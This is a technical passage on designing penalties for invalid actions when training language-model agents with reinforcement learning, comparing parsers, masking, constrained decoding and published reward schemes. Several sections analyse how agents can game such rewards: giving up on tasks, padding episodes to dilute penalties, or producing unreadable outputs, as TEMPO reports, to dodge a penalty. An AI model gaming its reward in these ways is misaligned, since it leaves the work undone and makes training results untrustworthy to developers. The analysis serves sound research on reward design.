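The penalty depends only on the strict parser, so an agent can incur it even on a turn when its command ran and helped. This separates formatting errors from poor choices of command, which the final score still reflects. With strict parsing alone, a good command in the wrong format would have the same effect as no command.

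Neither parser checks the command itself. If the malformed command at turn 2 of the shopping task had its tags in place, it would pass the strict parser, and the shop would still have to reject it. If an agent drafts a command in one field and corrects it in a second, the output fails the strict check, and the relaxed parser extracts the draft instead of the correction.

### Errors that the software creates

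Sometimes the model's output is correct and the parser damages it. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two models for coding agents, describes such faults in open-source parsers for vLLM, a program that runs language models. vLLM can send output in pieces while the model is still generating it, and the parsers were written as if each piece contained exactly one token. A piece can contain several, for example when the receiving program falls behind and vLLM merges the waiting pieces. If a piece included the tag that ends the reasoning, the parser silently dropped the rest of the piece after the tag. A correct choose[Harbour Trail Shoe] could then arrive without its first few characters, which looked exactly like a model misusing its tags.

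A second fault affected multi-turn conversations. The parser searched the whole prompt for a closing tag to decide whether the model had finished reasoning, so it could find a tag from an earlier turn and treat the new reasoning as already finished. Poolside fixed both faults and contributed the new parsers to vLLM.

If a streaming parser loses text during training, the penalty for invalid actions makes a correct output less likely. It could also bias the agent against using tools, since a tool call, unlike a plain answer, adds a boundary where the parser can lose text. Developers can look for these faults by storing the raw tokens and parsing the complete output afterwards. If the complete output parses but the streamed version didn't, the software caused the error.

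### Error messages, silence and early endings

The environment's response determines what the agent can learn from an error within the episode. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares ALFWorld and WebShop. In ALFWorld, every action whose preconditions aren't met produces the same reply, "Nothing happens," so the agent learns that the action failed but not why. WebShop gives no failure message. If the agent tries to click a button that isn't on the page, WebShop ignores the action and returns the same page.

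This difference affects the reported rates of invalid actions. Dupty and colleagues count an ALFWorld action as invalid if it produces the failure message or if the agent's output contains no well-formed command, but in WebShop they can count only outputs without a well-formed command. For an agent trained with GiGPO, a group-relative method, they report invalid action rates of 4.08% in ALFWorld and 0.14% in WebShop. The WebShop rate excludes clicks that the shop ignored. A trainer could find these clicks by checking for repeated pages, but this check would also flag an agent that returns to the search results to try another product, which can be sensible.

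A specific error message gives the agent more information for correcting an invalid action. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language models to tools, used to be ambiguous about whether a model should see errors in its arguments. The protocol's proposal 1303, *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors*, resolved this by returning the errors to the model so that it can read the message and correct the call. The protocol's specification (2025) gives a date in the wrong format as an example. It keeps a separate category for errors in the structure of the request itself, which models are less likely to be able to fix.

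At the other extreme, the environment can end the episode. In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent under this rule, so any malformed output ended the attempt with a score of 0. They then tested the agent under a more tolerant rule. If a tool call contained malformed JSON, a program first tried to repair it. If the repair failed, or the error was of another kind, the agent received an error message and continued. The average score on 1,176 questions rose from 0.699 to 0.711. The test doesn't show how much of this gain came from the automatic repairs and how much from the agent's own corrections.

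Using the tolerant rule during training brought no meaningful improvement. This may be because ending the episode gives the agent a strong incentive to avoid errors, which offsets the lost practice in recovering from them. However, the incentive varies because the agent loses the whole value of its current position when the episode ends. It loses 0.9 if success was 90% likely and almost nothing if it was going to fail anyway. In the shopping task, ending the episode would also give the good search at turn 1 a return of 0.

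The system can also discard the output and sample another from the same history, which uses compute but no turn. Wang and colleagues do this when the model's uncertainty has hardly changed since the previous turn, whether or not the command is valid. Removing this step lowered their success rate on WebShop from 81.6% to 63.7%. A trainer could apply the same method to invalid outputs. But if the discarded outputs never enter the training data, the policy gets no direct signal to avoid them, and the deployed agent will still need the retry system.

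### Masking and constrained decoding

Masking prevents invalid actions by setting their probability to practically zero before the agent chooses. If a policy gives four actions a probability of 0.25 each and one is invalid, masking replaces that action's score with a very large negative number, which raises the probability of each of the other three to 0.33.

The main comparison of masking with penalties comes from earlier work on games. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) trained small neural networks with PPO to collect resources in μRTS, a simple real-time strategy game. At each step, the agent had to select a unit by its location, and usually only two locations were valid. Huang and Ontañón compared masking with penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 per invalid action, using four training runs per setting. The table shows the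 average reward per episode at the end of training.

| Map | Chance that a random location is valid | Masking | Best penalty setting | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 12.5% | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 2% | 40.0 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.8% | 40.0 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.3% | 40.0 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

Penalties stopped most invalid selections. On the largest map, the agent with no penalty selected an invalid location on about 198 of 200 steps, and a penalty of 0.1 reduced this to 0. But the penalized agent still hadn't learned the task, earning an average reward of only 0.25. Since the agents with no penalty also failed on the three larger maps, the main obstacle was finding a useful action among so many invalid ones. On the 10 × 10 map, agents earned their first reward 0.05% of the way through training with masking, 1.57% with a penalty of 0.01, and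 3.43% with a penalty of 1.

Masking is likely to help a language-model agent less than it helped these networks, because the agent's pretraining and prompt already favour valid commands. Two other findings are more likely to carry over. First, agents trained with a mask performed worse once Huang and Ontañón removed it, so a developer who trains with a mask should plan to keep it in deployment. Second, the mask has to apply in the policy update as well as in the choice of actions. When the update used unmasked probabilities, the policy changed much more sharply between updates, and training on the largest map took 49% of the available steps to reach a reward of 40, compared with 18% when the update used masked probabilities.

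Constrained decoding is the equivalent of masking for language models. At each token, it rules out every continuation that would break a given grammar. It can prevent parse errors and most schema errors, but not execution errors. It can prevent state errors only if the grammar changes with the state, for example by allowing only the buttons on the current page. Wang and colleagues use a small version of the technique. When they cut the model's reasoning short, they force the tags that close the reasoning and open the command, then let the model write the command freely.

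Constrained decoding can also change which valid command the agent chooses. Suppose the model is equally likely to begin a product name with "Harbour" or "Ridge", but the completed name matches a product on the page 10% of the time after "Harbour" and 90% of the time after "Ridge". Retrying until the command is valid would select a Harbour product 10% of the time, while constrained decoding would select one 50% of the time, because the grammar allows both first words and then forces a valid ending.

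A less strict way to prevent invalid actions is to list the allowed actions in the prompt without enforcing them, as Dupty and colleagues do. After 100 steps of PPO training without an extra penalty, their agent still chose an unlisted action 32% of the time in ALFWorld. Another option is to fine-tune the model on its own successful episodes before reinforcement learning. When Wang and colleagues skipped this stage, their agent's success rate on WebShop fell from 81.6% to 61.3%. The drop may not be due only to invalid actions, because successful episodes teach good choices as well as correct format.

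### What an error costs without a penalty

Errors that the environment doesn't prevent usually have a cost of their own, and a value estimator trained only on final scores can learn it. Let $c(h)$ be the natural cost of an error at history $h$, the difference in expected final score between a valid command and an invalid one:

$$c(h) = Q(h, a_{\text{valid}}) - Q(h, a_{\text{invalid}})$$

In the shopping task, the agent needs four more commands after the search: open the product page, select the colour, select the fit and buy. Suppose the task has a turn limit and the agent makes no further mistakes. With five or more turns left, a malformed command doesn't affect the score. With four left, the wasted turn forces the agent to skip one of the options, which lowers the score from 1 to 0.75. With two left, the agent could have bought the shoe without selecting any options and scored 0.5, but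 after the error it can't buy anything and scores 0.

Losing a turn to an invalid command already lowers the expected return by $c(h)$. An explicit penalty $p$ increases the reduction to $c(h) + p$, so a trainer who sets $p$ to account for the lost turn counts that turn twice.

Invalid actions can waste much of an episode. In one ALFWorld episode from Dupty and colleagues, an agent had to cool a mug but kept trying to go to the place where it already was. It received "Nothing happens." on 31 of its 50 turns and failed. Their training records suggest that agents learn to avoid wasting turns even without an extra penalty. With the penalty switched off, the share of turns that produced the failure message fell from 45.7% around training step 25 to 31.3% around step 100. This was a single run, and the agent was improving in other ways too. Errors were still common at step 100, so agents may learn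 only slowly from wasted turns alone.

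## How large a penalty, and at which turn

An explicit penalty comes on top of an error's natural cost, and the reason to add one is speed. Suppose 70% of attempts succeed and a malformed command lowers that chance by 5 points. With about 175 attempts of each kind, random variation in the two success rates would still be as large as the effect, whereas a penalty marks every error the first time it occurs. The trainer then has to choose the size of the penalty and the turn that carries it. Both choices enter the return:

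$$G_t = \gamma^{T-t}R - \sum_{j=t}^{T}\gamma^{j-t}\,w_j\,c_j$$

Here $c_j$ is the penalty for an error at turn $j$, or 0 if that turn has no error, and $w_j$ is the turn weight. The score that the error itself loses, $c(h)$, has no separate term because the final score $R$ already includes it.

### Two places to put the same penalty

In the shopping episode, the agent makes its only error at turn 2. The table shows the Monte Carlo labels with $\gamma = 0.95$ when the trainer subtracts 0.1 at that turn and when the trainer subtracts 0.1 from the final score.

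| Turn | No penalty | 0.1 at turn 2 | 0.1 off the final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.774 | 0.679 | 0.696 |
| 2 | 0.815 | 0.715 | 0.733 |
| 3 | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.772 |
| 4 | 0.903 | 0.903 | 0.812 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Applying the penalty at turn 2 lowers only the labels for turns 1 and 2. Subtracting it from the final score instead lowers every label, and lowers the label for turn 6 the most, even though the agent bought the right shoe on that turn.

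A good value estimator removes most of this difference. The malformed command is part of the history, so from turn 3 on the estimator can learn to predict the lower score, and the penalty cancels when PPO subtracts the prediction from the return. With $\gamma = 1$, moving the penalty from turn 2 to the end is potential-based shaping, so the true advantages stay the same. GRPO has no value estimator, so if the trainer subtracts the penalty from the final score, the purchase at turn 6 gets less credit because of a mistake four turns earlier.

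With a discount below 1, the placement of the penalty matters even for a perfect estimator. At turn 2, the deduction from the final score is discounted to $0.1 \times 0.95^4 = 0.081$, and the agent can shrink it further by prolonging the episode. Delay also shrinks the reward for success, but a failed episode has no such reward to offset the incentive to delay. Moonshot AI's Kimi-Researcher avoids this problem by discounting only correct episodes.

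Placing the penalty at the turn of the error also suits an estimator that trains on one-step bootstrapped labels. The final score takes several training passes to affect the labels for early turns, but the label for turn 2, $-0.1 + 0.95\,\hat V(h_3)$, already includes the penalty in the first pass.

### Constant, rising and falling weights

A constant weight of 1 penalizes errors equally at every turn. A trainer could instead let the weight rise over the episode ($w_j = j/T$), let it fall ($w_j = (T-j+1)/T$), or penalize only errors at the last turn. The table shows the penalty for an error with $c = 0.1$. The two right-hand columns show how the penalty for an error at turn 2 changes with what the agent does afterwards.

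| Weight | Turn 2 of 6 | Turn 6 of 6 | Turn 2, episode lasts 12 turns | Turn 2, agent stops there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Rising | 0.033 | 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.1 |
| Falling | 0.083 | 0.017 | 0.092 | 0.05 |
| Last turn only | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

A penalty weight that rises over the episode penalizes errors less early on, while the agent is still learning how an unfamiliar tool works, and fully once the agent has seen several error messages. But late errors often already lower the final score the most, because few turns are left to make up for them, and a rising weight also gives them the largest penalty.

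A penalty weight that falls over the episode may be useful because an early error often barely lowers the final score, since the agent has turns to spare. The higher early weight makes up for this. Another argument is that a malformed output stays in the history, where the model may copy it, so an early one can affect more turns. This argument may be weaker, because that damage also lowers the final score and the weight partly counts it twice.

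A penalty applied only at the last turn covers a malformed final answer, which the agent cannot repair, but not earlier errors that it recovered from. If the environment ends the episode at the first error, that error is always on the last turn, so penalizing only the last turn is the same as penalizing errors equally at every turn.

Another problem with rising and falling weights is that they depend on $T$, which is unknown until the episode ends. A trainer can still compute the labels afterwards, but the penalty for an error at turn 2 then depends on the agent's later choices, and the agent can learn to exploit this. It can reduce the penalty for an old error by adding harmless turns under a rising weight, or by stopping at once under a falling one. The estimator also has to predict the episode's length to predict the penalty. Replacing $T$ with the turn limit avoids these problems, as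 long as the estimator's input includes the turn number. With a limit of 15 turns, the penalties for errors at turns 2 and 6 would be 0.013 and 0.04 under the rising weight, and 0.093 and 0.067 under the falling one.

Discounting changes the balance between penalty and success even when the penalty weight is constant. When the agent chooses its output at turn $j$, a penalty at that turn counts in full, but a later success is discounted. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a success at turn 50 is worth 0.081 at turn 1, less than the 0.1 penalty for a single error there. Multiplying the 0.1 by $\gamma^{T-j}$, where $T$ is the final turn, would keep the penalty at a tenth of the discounted success at every turn. For turns up to and including the error, this gives the same returns as deducting 0.1 from the final score.

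### When penalties outweigh success

Penalties can add up until they reverse the order of outcomes. With no discount and a constant weight, a success with $n$ errors returns $1 - cn$, while a failure without errors returns 0. The success is no better once

$$n \ge \frac{1}{c}$$

which is ten errors for $c = 0.1$. Long episodes can easily contain that many. The ALFWorld agent that received "Nothing happens." on 31 of its 50 turns would have returned −2.1 even if it had completed the task. A penalty below one divided by the turn limit rules out such reversals, which means less than 0.067 for 15 turns and less than 0.02 for 50.

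Penalties have to be smaller when a task gives partial credit. In the shopping task, buying the shoe in the wrong colour scores 0.75. With $c = 0.1$, a purchase that earns the full score of 1 but includes three errors returns 0.7, which is less than an error-free purchase in the wrong colour. The trainer therefore has to compare the total penalty with the smallest difference in score that matters, which may be much smaller than the full reward for success.

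A second break-even point concerns agents that can give up. Let $p$ be the probability of success if the agent tries, and $k$ the number of errors it should expect to make. Trying returns $p - ck$ on average. If stopping at once scores 0 and involves no errors, stopping is better when

$$p < ck$$

or $p < 0.1k$ for $c = 0.1$. An agent with a 25% chance of success and three expected errors would return −0.05 by trying, so the best policy under this reward is to give up on a task that it could solve one time in four. On a task of 300 turns with errors on 5% of them, $k$ is 15 and $ck$ is 1.5, so giving up is better even if success is certain.

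The same comparison applies in the middle of an episode, with $p$ and $k$ referring to what remains. Earlier penalties don't affect it, because the agent has incurred them whether it stops or continues. An agent can also give up by making a quick, mediocre attempt. If buying the first plausible shoe scores 0.5, and a careful search scores 1 or 0 and averages two errors, the search is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 70% of the time, rather than 50% without penalties.

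A trainer can lower the threshold by penalizing the agent for stopping early. If that penalty is $m$, stopping is better only when $p < ck - m$. The trainer can remove the incentive to stop early by penalizing errors only in successful episodes and capping the total penalty at the reward for success, because the return from trying is then never below 0.

### Seven published designs

Seven published designs differ widely in how large a penalty they apply and at which turn. Chen and colleagues' VETTA and Poolside's Laguna train agents for simulated environments and for coding. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (Ding, Le and colleagues, 2025) proposes GTPO, a method for models that solve maths problems by running code. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model by having it play games against itself. *TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng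 and colleagues, 2026) trains research and coding agents that can return to saved states, and *RODS* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) generates new tool-use tasks during training. *TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) applies to single answers instead of multi-turn episodes, but unusually, it sets the penalty from the group's results.

| Design | Size relative to the success reward | Where the penalty falls |
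|---|---|---|
| VETTA (Chen and colleagues) | 1/100, or 1/1,000 in ScienceWorld | The turn of the error |
| Laguna (Poolside), malformed call | −0.1 in place of the test result | The last turn |
| Laguna (Poolside), failed tool call | 1/20 | The tokens of that step |
| GTPO (Ding and colleagues) | 1/10 | The turn of the error, or turn 1 if it has no tool call |
| MARSHAL (Yuan and colleagues) | 2.5 times the gap between best and worst result | The turn of the error, which ends the game |
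| RODS (Fang and colleagues) | The share of malformed turns, in a stage with no success reward | The whole episode |
| TreeFlex (Li and colleagues) | The full success reward | The turn of the error, in successful searches only |
| TEMPO (Zhang and Stadie) | Depends on the other answers in the group | The whole answer |

None of the seven papers uses a weight that rises or falls with the turn number. An error's position still matters because of discounting, because the penalty is applied to a particular turn, or because the error ends the episode.

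### Small penalties at the turn of the error

VETTA has the smallest penalties. Its reward for success is 10, and its penalty for an invalid action is 0.1 in ALFWorld, WebShop and Sokoban. The format penalty in ScienceWorld is 0.01. Without a discount, it would take 100 invalid actions to cancel the reward for success in the first three environments, which have limits of only 15 or 50 turns. But VETTA's turn-level values use a discount of 0.95. If the agent completes an ALFWorld task at turn 50, invalid actions on the first 11 turns are enough to make the return from turn 1 negative. The token-level values have no discount, so it still takes 100 invalid actions to cancel the reward.

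In the version of Sokoban with rewards along the way, every step also carries a penalty of 0.1. An invalid move therefore carries twice the penalty of a valid one that achieves nothing.

GTPO uses a constant weight of 0.1 in the penalized return. It subtracts this amount on each turn with a malformed tool call and discounts the result over later turns. Training episodes have at most three turns, so penalties can't exceed 0.3 in total. A correct answer therefore keeps at least 0.7 before discounting, which is more than the maximum of 0.5 that a wrong answer can earn if its code resembles the code of correct attempts.

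The method also penalizes turn 1 by 0.1 if it contains no tool call. Ding and colleagues wanted at least one call per episode, and they had observed that episodes with any calls always had one on the first turn, so they could check after turn 1 instead of at the end. The rule would penalize an agent that sensibly plans first and calls a tool later.

The GRPO baseline is much harsher, since one format error anywhere sets the reward to 0, even if the answer is correct. Replacing this with turn-level rewards raised the average score on two maths benchmarks from 43.9% to 46.2%. Accuracy rose from 67.1% to 72.2% on MATH 500 but fell from 20.6% to 20.2% on the harder AIME 2024. The change also gave each turn its own return, so the milder penalty may not have caused the gain.

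The harsher rule did not produce better formatting either. After 40 training steps, about 99% of episodes were free of format errors with the full GTPO method and about 97% with GRPO. This suggests that a small penalty on the faulty turn can teach correct format at least as well as a large one spread over the episode. The full method averaged 46.9% with a discount of 0.9, 46.2% with no discount, and 45.4% with a discount of 0.5. These differences are too small, and the episodes too short at up to three turns, to show much about discounting in long episodes.

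### Laguna's ordered checks

Poolside runs a series of checks on each finished attempt, and the first one that fails sets the reward.

| Check, in order | Reward |
|---|---|
| Malformed tool call, or a violation of the chat template (the markup that separates messages) | −0.1 |
| The agent stops before making a minimum number of tool calls | −0.1 |
| The attempt reaches the time limit or the step limit | 0 |
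| The task's own test | 1 if it passes, 0 if not |

The last check depends on the task. Coding tasks use the repository's unit tests, terminal tasks use scripts that inspect the final state, and maths problems require the exact number. Only this check can give a positive reward.

Because the checks run in order, the penalty for a parse error replaces the test result instead of being subtracted from it. An attempt whose code would have passed the tests scores −0.1, so the error lowers its score by 1.1, eleven times the nominal penalty. How often this happens depends on which turns count, and Poolside's description is ambiguous about that. The check fails if the attempt "contains" a malformed call, but Poolside applies the penalty "only to the last turn". If a malformed call at any turn fails the check, an agent that made one early mistake and recovered loses its whole reward. If only the last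 turn matters, the early mistake doesn't affect the check. The second reading better fits Poolside's stated aim of not overwhelming the test result.

The second check makes giving up unattractive. Suppose an attempt ends in a parse error with probability $q$ and otherwise succeeds with probability $p$. Trying returns $(1-q)p - 0.1q$, and stopping too early returns −0.1. The difference is

$$(1-q)p - 0.1q + 0.1 = (1-q)(p + 0.1)$$

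which is never negative. An agent could still make the minimum number of calls and then give up for a score of 0. Trying beats this when $(1-q)p > 0.1q$. With a 10% risk of a parse error, a success probability of just over 1% is enough. Poolside also drops tasks that the starting model never solved, so $p$ is rarely close to 0.

A separate penalty of 0.05 applies to the tokens of any step whose tool call led to an execution error. It doesn't change the attempt's reward, so it can't accumulate over a long episode and cancel the reward for success. If Poolside subtracts it directly from those tokens' advantage, it will seldom change whether training encourages or discourages them. For example, a successful attempt has an advantage of 0.6 when the others in its group average a reward of 0.4, and the failed step would still have 0.55. The penalty matters most when all attempts succeed, because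 every advantage is then 0 and training discourages only the failed steps. Like any penalty on execution errors, it can also discourage useful experiments.

### Three ways to limit the total

MARSHAL ends the game at the first invalid action and gives the agent a penalty of 10. The games are noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi. Scores range from −2 to 2 in the first two and from 0 to 4 in Hanabi, so an invalid action is far worse than losing. Because the game ends, the agent can incur the penalty only once. Returns are not discounted, so the penalty lowers the return of every earlier move, good or bad, by the full 10.

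Such a penalty is less risky in a game than in an open-ended task because the player can't decline to play. Each correctly formatted move also earns 0.05. If an agent could give up without penalty on a task scored 0 or 1, and trying carried a 10% risk of a 2.5-point penalty for an invalid action, trying would be worthwhile only if the agent succeeded more than 25% of the time.

RODS limits the total by averaging. Its format reward is

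$$r_{\text{format}} = \frac{N - n_{-3}}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of turns and $n_{-3}$ the number with a format error. One malformed command costs 0.17 in an episode of six turns and 0.02 in one of 50, and no number of errors can cost more than 1. The drawback is the same as with a rising weight, since extra valid turns dilute an error. If the agent stretched the shopping episode to 12 turns, its format reward would rise from 0.83 to 0.92.

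Fang and colleagues use this reward only in the first of three training stages, on 100 simple tasks. They then switch to the share of user requests that the agent resolves, so format is never traded off against success. A second term in the first stage distinguishes calls that break the tool's schema from well-formed calls that fail when executed. As printed, the formula multiplies both terms by 0 unless at least one call has failed in one of these two ways, so an episode of flawless calls would get a reward of 0, which is presumably an error in the notation. All the trained models in their main comparison went through the same first stage, so the results don't show how much it helped.

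TreeFlex avoids penalizing failed attempts. It gives a turn with a malformed or rejected tool call a penalty $Q = -1$ and computes the turn's advantage as

$$A = \frac{\text{clip}(R + Q,\ 0,\ 1) - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where clip limits its first argument to the range from 0 to 1. In a successful search, the faulty turn counts as if the search had failed. In a failed search, $R + Q$ is −1, which clipping raises to 0, so the penalty has no effect. If two searches out of eight succeed, the turns of a successful search have an advantage of +1.73, and a malformed call within it has −0.58, the same as every turn of a failed search. The malformed command in the shopping episode would get this treatment while the other five turns kept full credit.

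The mean and standard deviation come from the final scores alone, so penalizing one turn doesn't change the credit given to other turns. In research tasks, a turn that strays from its assigned instruction gets a penalty of −0.2, which lowers its advantage only from +1.73 to +1.27. Neither penalty makes giving up attractive, because a failed search never scores below 0.

The drawback of this design is that training does not single out errors in failed searches. It discourages a malformed call only as much as the sensible turns around it, and not at all if all eight searches fail. The penalty for format errors is most precise on tasks the agent has already mastered, because when all eight searches succeed, the method divides by 1 instead of a standard deviation of 0, so a malformed call has an advantage of −1 and other turns have 0.

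### Size relative to the rest of the group

In group-relative training, the nominal size of a penalty can be misleading. If three attempts succeed with a score of 1 and a fourth scores $-c$ because of a malformed output, dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +0.58 and −1.73 whatever the value of $c$. The size matters only once the group contains a third score. Suppose one attempt succeeds, two fail normally with a score of 0, and one is malformed:

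| Penalty | Success | Each normal failure | Malformed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +1.72 | −0.50 | −0.72 |
| 10 | +0.72 | +0.50 | −1.72 |

With the larger penalty, training reinforces the failures almost as strongly as the success. MARSHAL subtracts the average without dividing by the standard deviation, but the penalty for an invalid action still lowers the average and makes ordinary losses look better. The effect is small if errors are rare, since one penalty of 10 among 100 games lowers the average by about 0.1.

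A value estimator has a similar difficulty with large, rare penalties. If half of all attempts succeed and no penalties occur, the variance of a Monte Carlo label is 0.25. If 1% of attempts instead end with a penalty of ten times the success reward, the variance rises to 1.34. Most of the estimator's squared error then comes from a few malformed outputs that it may be unable to predict.

*TEMPO* offers evidence that a penalty can also be too small. The model predicts the outcome of past events, such as court cases, using only information from before a cutoff date, and training penalizes claims that draw on later information. In the first version, the share of answers that the parser couldn't read rose from 2% to over 90% within 200 steps. Zhang and Stadie attribute this to a penalty for malformed answers that was too weak compared with the pressure to avoid later information. An unreadable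 answer contains no claims to check, so it may have been the easier way to avoid the penalty for using later information.

The same could happen to an agent. If the penalty were 0.5 for buying the wrong item and 0.01 for each malformed command, an agent unsure of its choice could do better by sending malformed commands until it ran out of turns. To prevent this, the total penalty for invalid actions has to exceed any penalty the agent can avoid by taking them.

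The second version of *TEMPO* had the opposite problem. Its penalty had no upper limit, and the negative advantages of malformed answers grew to between 11 and 99 times the positive ones of valid answers. On one task, training began to degenerate at step 35 and stopped at step 63. Zhang and Stadie name the unlimited penalty as one of three causes. The final method gives malformed answers an advantage of

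$$f = \max\big(\min(a) - 1,\ -5\max(a)\big)$$

where $a$ contains the advantages of the valid answers in the group. The first term places a malformed answer 1 below the worst valid one. The second limits the penalty to five times the best advantage. If the valid advantages run from −0.8 to 1.2, the penalty is −1.8. If they run only from −0.1 to 0.1, the limit applies and the penalty is −0.5. With a single valid answer, that answer gets 0 and the malformed ones get −1, and training skips a group with no valid answers. Long malformed answers get a smaller penalty, because they often contain useful reasoning followed by a small formatting mistake.

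Training stopped degenerating after Zhang and Stadie introduced the limit, though they changed the sampling temperature and the clipping rule at the same time. But the limit can defeat the formula's purpose, which is to rank malformed answers below all valid ones. Suppose ten valid answers do equally well and an eleventh does badly. Leaving aside an adjustment for the batch average, each of the ten gets an advantage of +0.32 and the eleventh gets −3.16. A malformed answer then gets −1.58, so training discourages it only half as much as the bad valid answer.

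## What error penalties do to learning

In published comparisons, training with error penalties lowered the scores of an agent that queries a knowledge base but raised those of agents in ALFWorld and some other settings. Which behaviour the trainer counts as an error seems to matter at least as much as the size of the penalty.

### A penalty on guesses and slow queries

In *KnowCoder-A1*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions from a knowledge base, a store of facts in which named relations link people, places and things. The model searches for suitable relations, writes database queries and reads the results or error messages. They used GRPO in two phases and rewarded only the final answer. The first phase favoured answers that were correct even if incomplete, and the second weighted correctness and completeness equally.

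In a separate experiment, they added two penalties, capped at a total of 0.5. The agent lost 0.2 for each call that named a relation or type it had not yet seen in a reply, which they call a hallucination, and 0.2 for each query that timed out after 300 seconds. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the correctness and completeness of the answers, on three sets of questions.

| Penalties | WebQSP | CWQ | GrailQA |
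|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 68.3 | 80.5 |
| Second phase only | 73.3 | 68.0 | 78.1 |
| Both phases | 71.5 | 64.9 | 73.0 |

Penalties in both phases lowered the scores by 5.7, 3.4 and 7.5 points. Penalties in the second phase alone lowered them by 3.9, 0.3 and 2.4 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that the penalties discouraged exploratory attempts that would eventually have found the answer, but they did not test this explanation.

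The size of the penalties may also have contributed. Suppose a question has two correct answers. In the first phase, an agent that names only one earns 0.93, including 0.1 for correct format. An agent that names both earns the maximum of 1, but if it guessed a relation along the way and the penalty is subtracted from this total, it earns 0.8, less than the incomplete answer. In the second phase, the incomplete answer earns only 0.77, so the complete answer still scores higher after one guess, but not after two.

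These results provide little evidence about malformed commands. A relation that the agent hasn't seen may still exist, and a model that remembers it from pretraining can skip a search. A query that times out is an execution error, not an invalid action. In the run without penalties, the number of invalid tool calls still fell during training.

### Three weights for a repeated observation

Dupty and colleagues penalize every turn whose observation exactly matches one from earlier in the episode. In ALFWorld, invalid actions all produce the reply "Nothing happens," so the penalty applies to every one after the first in an episode. It also applies to some valid actions, such as going back to a place whose description hasn't changed.

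They tried three weights with PPO. A penalty of 1/10 of the success reward destabilized training, 1/100 gave the same results as no penalty, and 1/40 brought a clear improvement. They give no scores for the sweep, but 1/10 may have been too large because the agent repeated observations so often. In their training records, the agent without a penalty took about 47 turns per episode around training step 25, and about 70% of those turns repeated an observation. Without discounting, the penalties for these roughly 33 repeats would have totaled 3.3 times the success reward at a weight of 1/10, 0.8 times at 1/40 and 0.3 times at 1/100.

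The penalty weight that worked, 0.025, is slightly above 0.02, the limit that rules out reversals in 50-turn episodes. The weight that made no difference is well below that limit. The limit is therefore cautious, and a trainer who stays within it may choose a penalty too small to help.

A closer comparison kept the starting model, random seed and training games the same and set the penalty to either 1/40 or zero. The table shows the results in ALFWorld after 100 training steps.

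| | No penalty | Penalty of 1/40 |
|---|---|---|
| Success in familiar scenes | 39.1% | 57.8% |
| Success in unfamiliar scenes | 34.4% | 52.3% |
| Different locations visited per episode, familiar scenes | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| Valid actions, familiar scenes | 68.0% | 82.4% |
| Invalid actions followed by a valid one, familiar scenes | 47.2% | 59.9% |

There was only one run of each kind, but the differences are large. The penalty may mainly have sped up learning that would have happened anyway. After the full 300 steps, 97.4% of the penalized agent's actions in familiar scenes were valid, compared with 98.0% for an agent trained with GiGPO, the group-relative method, and no penalty. The penalized agent succeeded more often, in 95.3% of episodes against 89.1%, but the penalty may not explain that gap because the two agents also used different training algorithms.

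### More comparisons, and errors that grow without a penalty

*Agentic-TTT* (Lu and Kankanhalli, 2026) reports one of the few comparisons with repeated training runs. Its agent can answer a question directly or first adapt a model to it with one of several training methods. The environment rejects invalid actions, such as loading an adaptation that doesn't exist. A correct answer scored 1, and the penalty subtracted 0.075 for each rejected action, up to a total of 0.3. Across three runs with the penalty and three without, the penalty raised the share of correct answers from 46.7% to 51.0%. The share of episodes that used all six permitted actions fell from 21.2% to 13.3%. The standard deviations for correct answers were 2.7 percentage points without the penalty and 1.2 with it, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

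The same paper reports a similar gain from changing the supervised fine-tuning that came before reinforcement learning. Giving action tokens four times the weight of reasoning tokens raised the share of questions the final agent answered correctly from 46.4% to 51.0% and cut its rate of malformed actions from 4.1% to 1.7%. Fine-tuning that puts more weight on actions can therefore partly replace a penalty for malformed ones.

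*Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) reports the effect of penalising faulty code in a model that solves maths problems by running programs. With a penalty of 0.1, accuracy on the 2024 AIME peaked at 43.1%, compared with 37.9% without a penalty. The 5.2-point difference is about one and a half of the exam's 30 problems. With a penalty of 0.5, accuracy was erratic, reaching 41.4% and then dropping sharply, but that run began from a different model, so the larger penalty may not be the cause.

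*Replan for Error Recovery* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to choose a robot arm's actions. The environment subtracts a penalty when the arm misplaces an object or picks up an irrelevant one, and refunds it when the agent corrects the mistake. Removing this penalty lowered the share of tasks completed only from 34.1% to 32.0%, but the share completed without any such mistake fell from 20.9% to 2.8%. A final score that ignores mistakes would therefore hardly show the penalty's large effect on how the agent completed its tasks.

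*Nanbeige 4.2-3B* (2026), a report by Nanbeige LLM Lab on a small general-purpose agent model, provides less direct evidence. The lab added turn-level penalties for recurring action errors. During training, the error rate fell by about 20% relative to its starting level, and the score on a set of test tasks rose from 66.0 to a peak of 71.0. The rubrics behind the penalties also scored how much useful information each turn gained, and the agent received a separate reward for the outcome. The lab had also selected relatively easy tasks with short episodes, which it found made training more stable. Without a run that omits the penalties, their contribution to the five-point gain is unknown.

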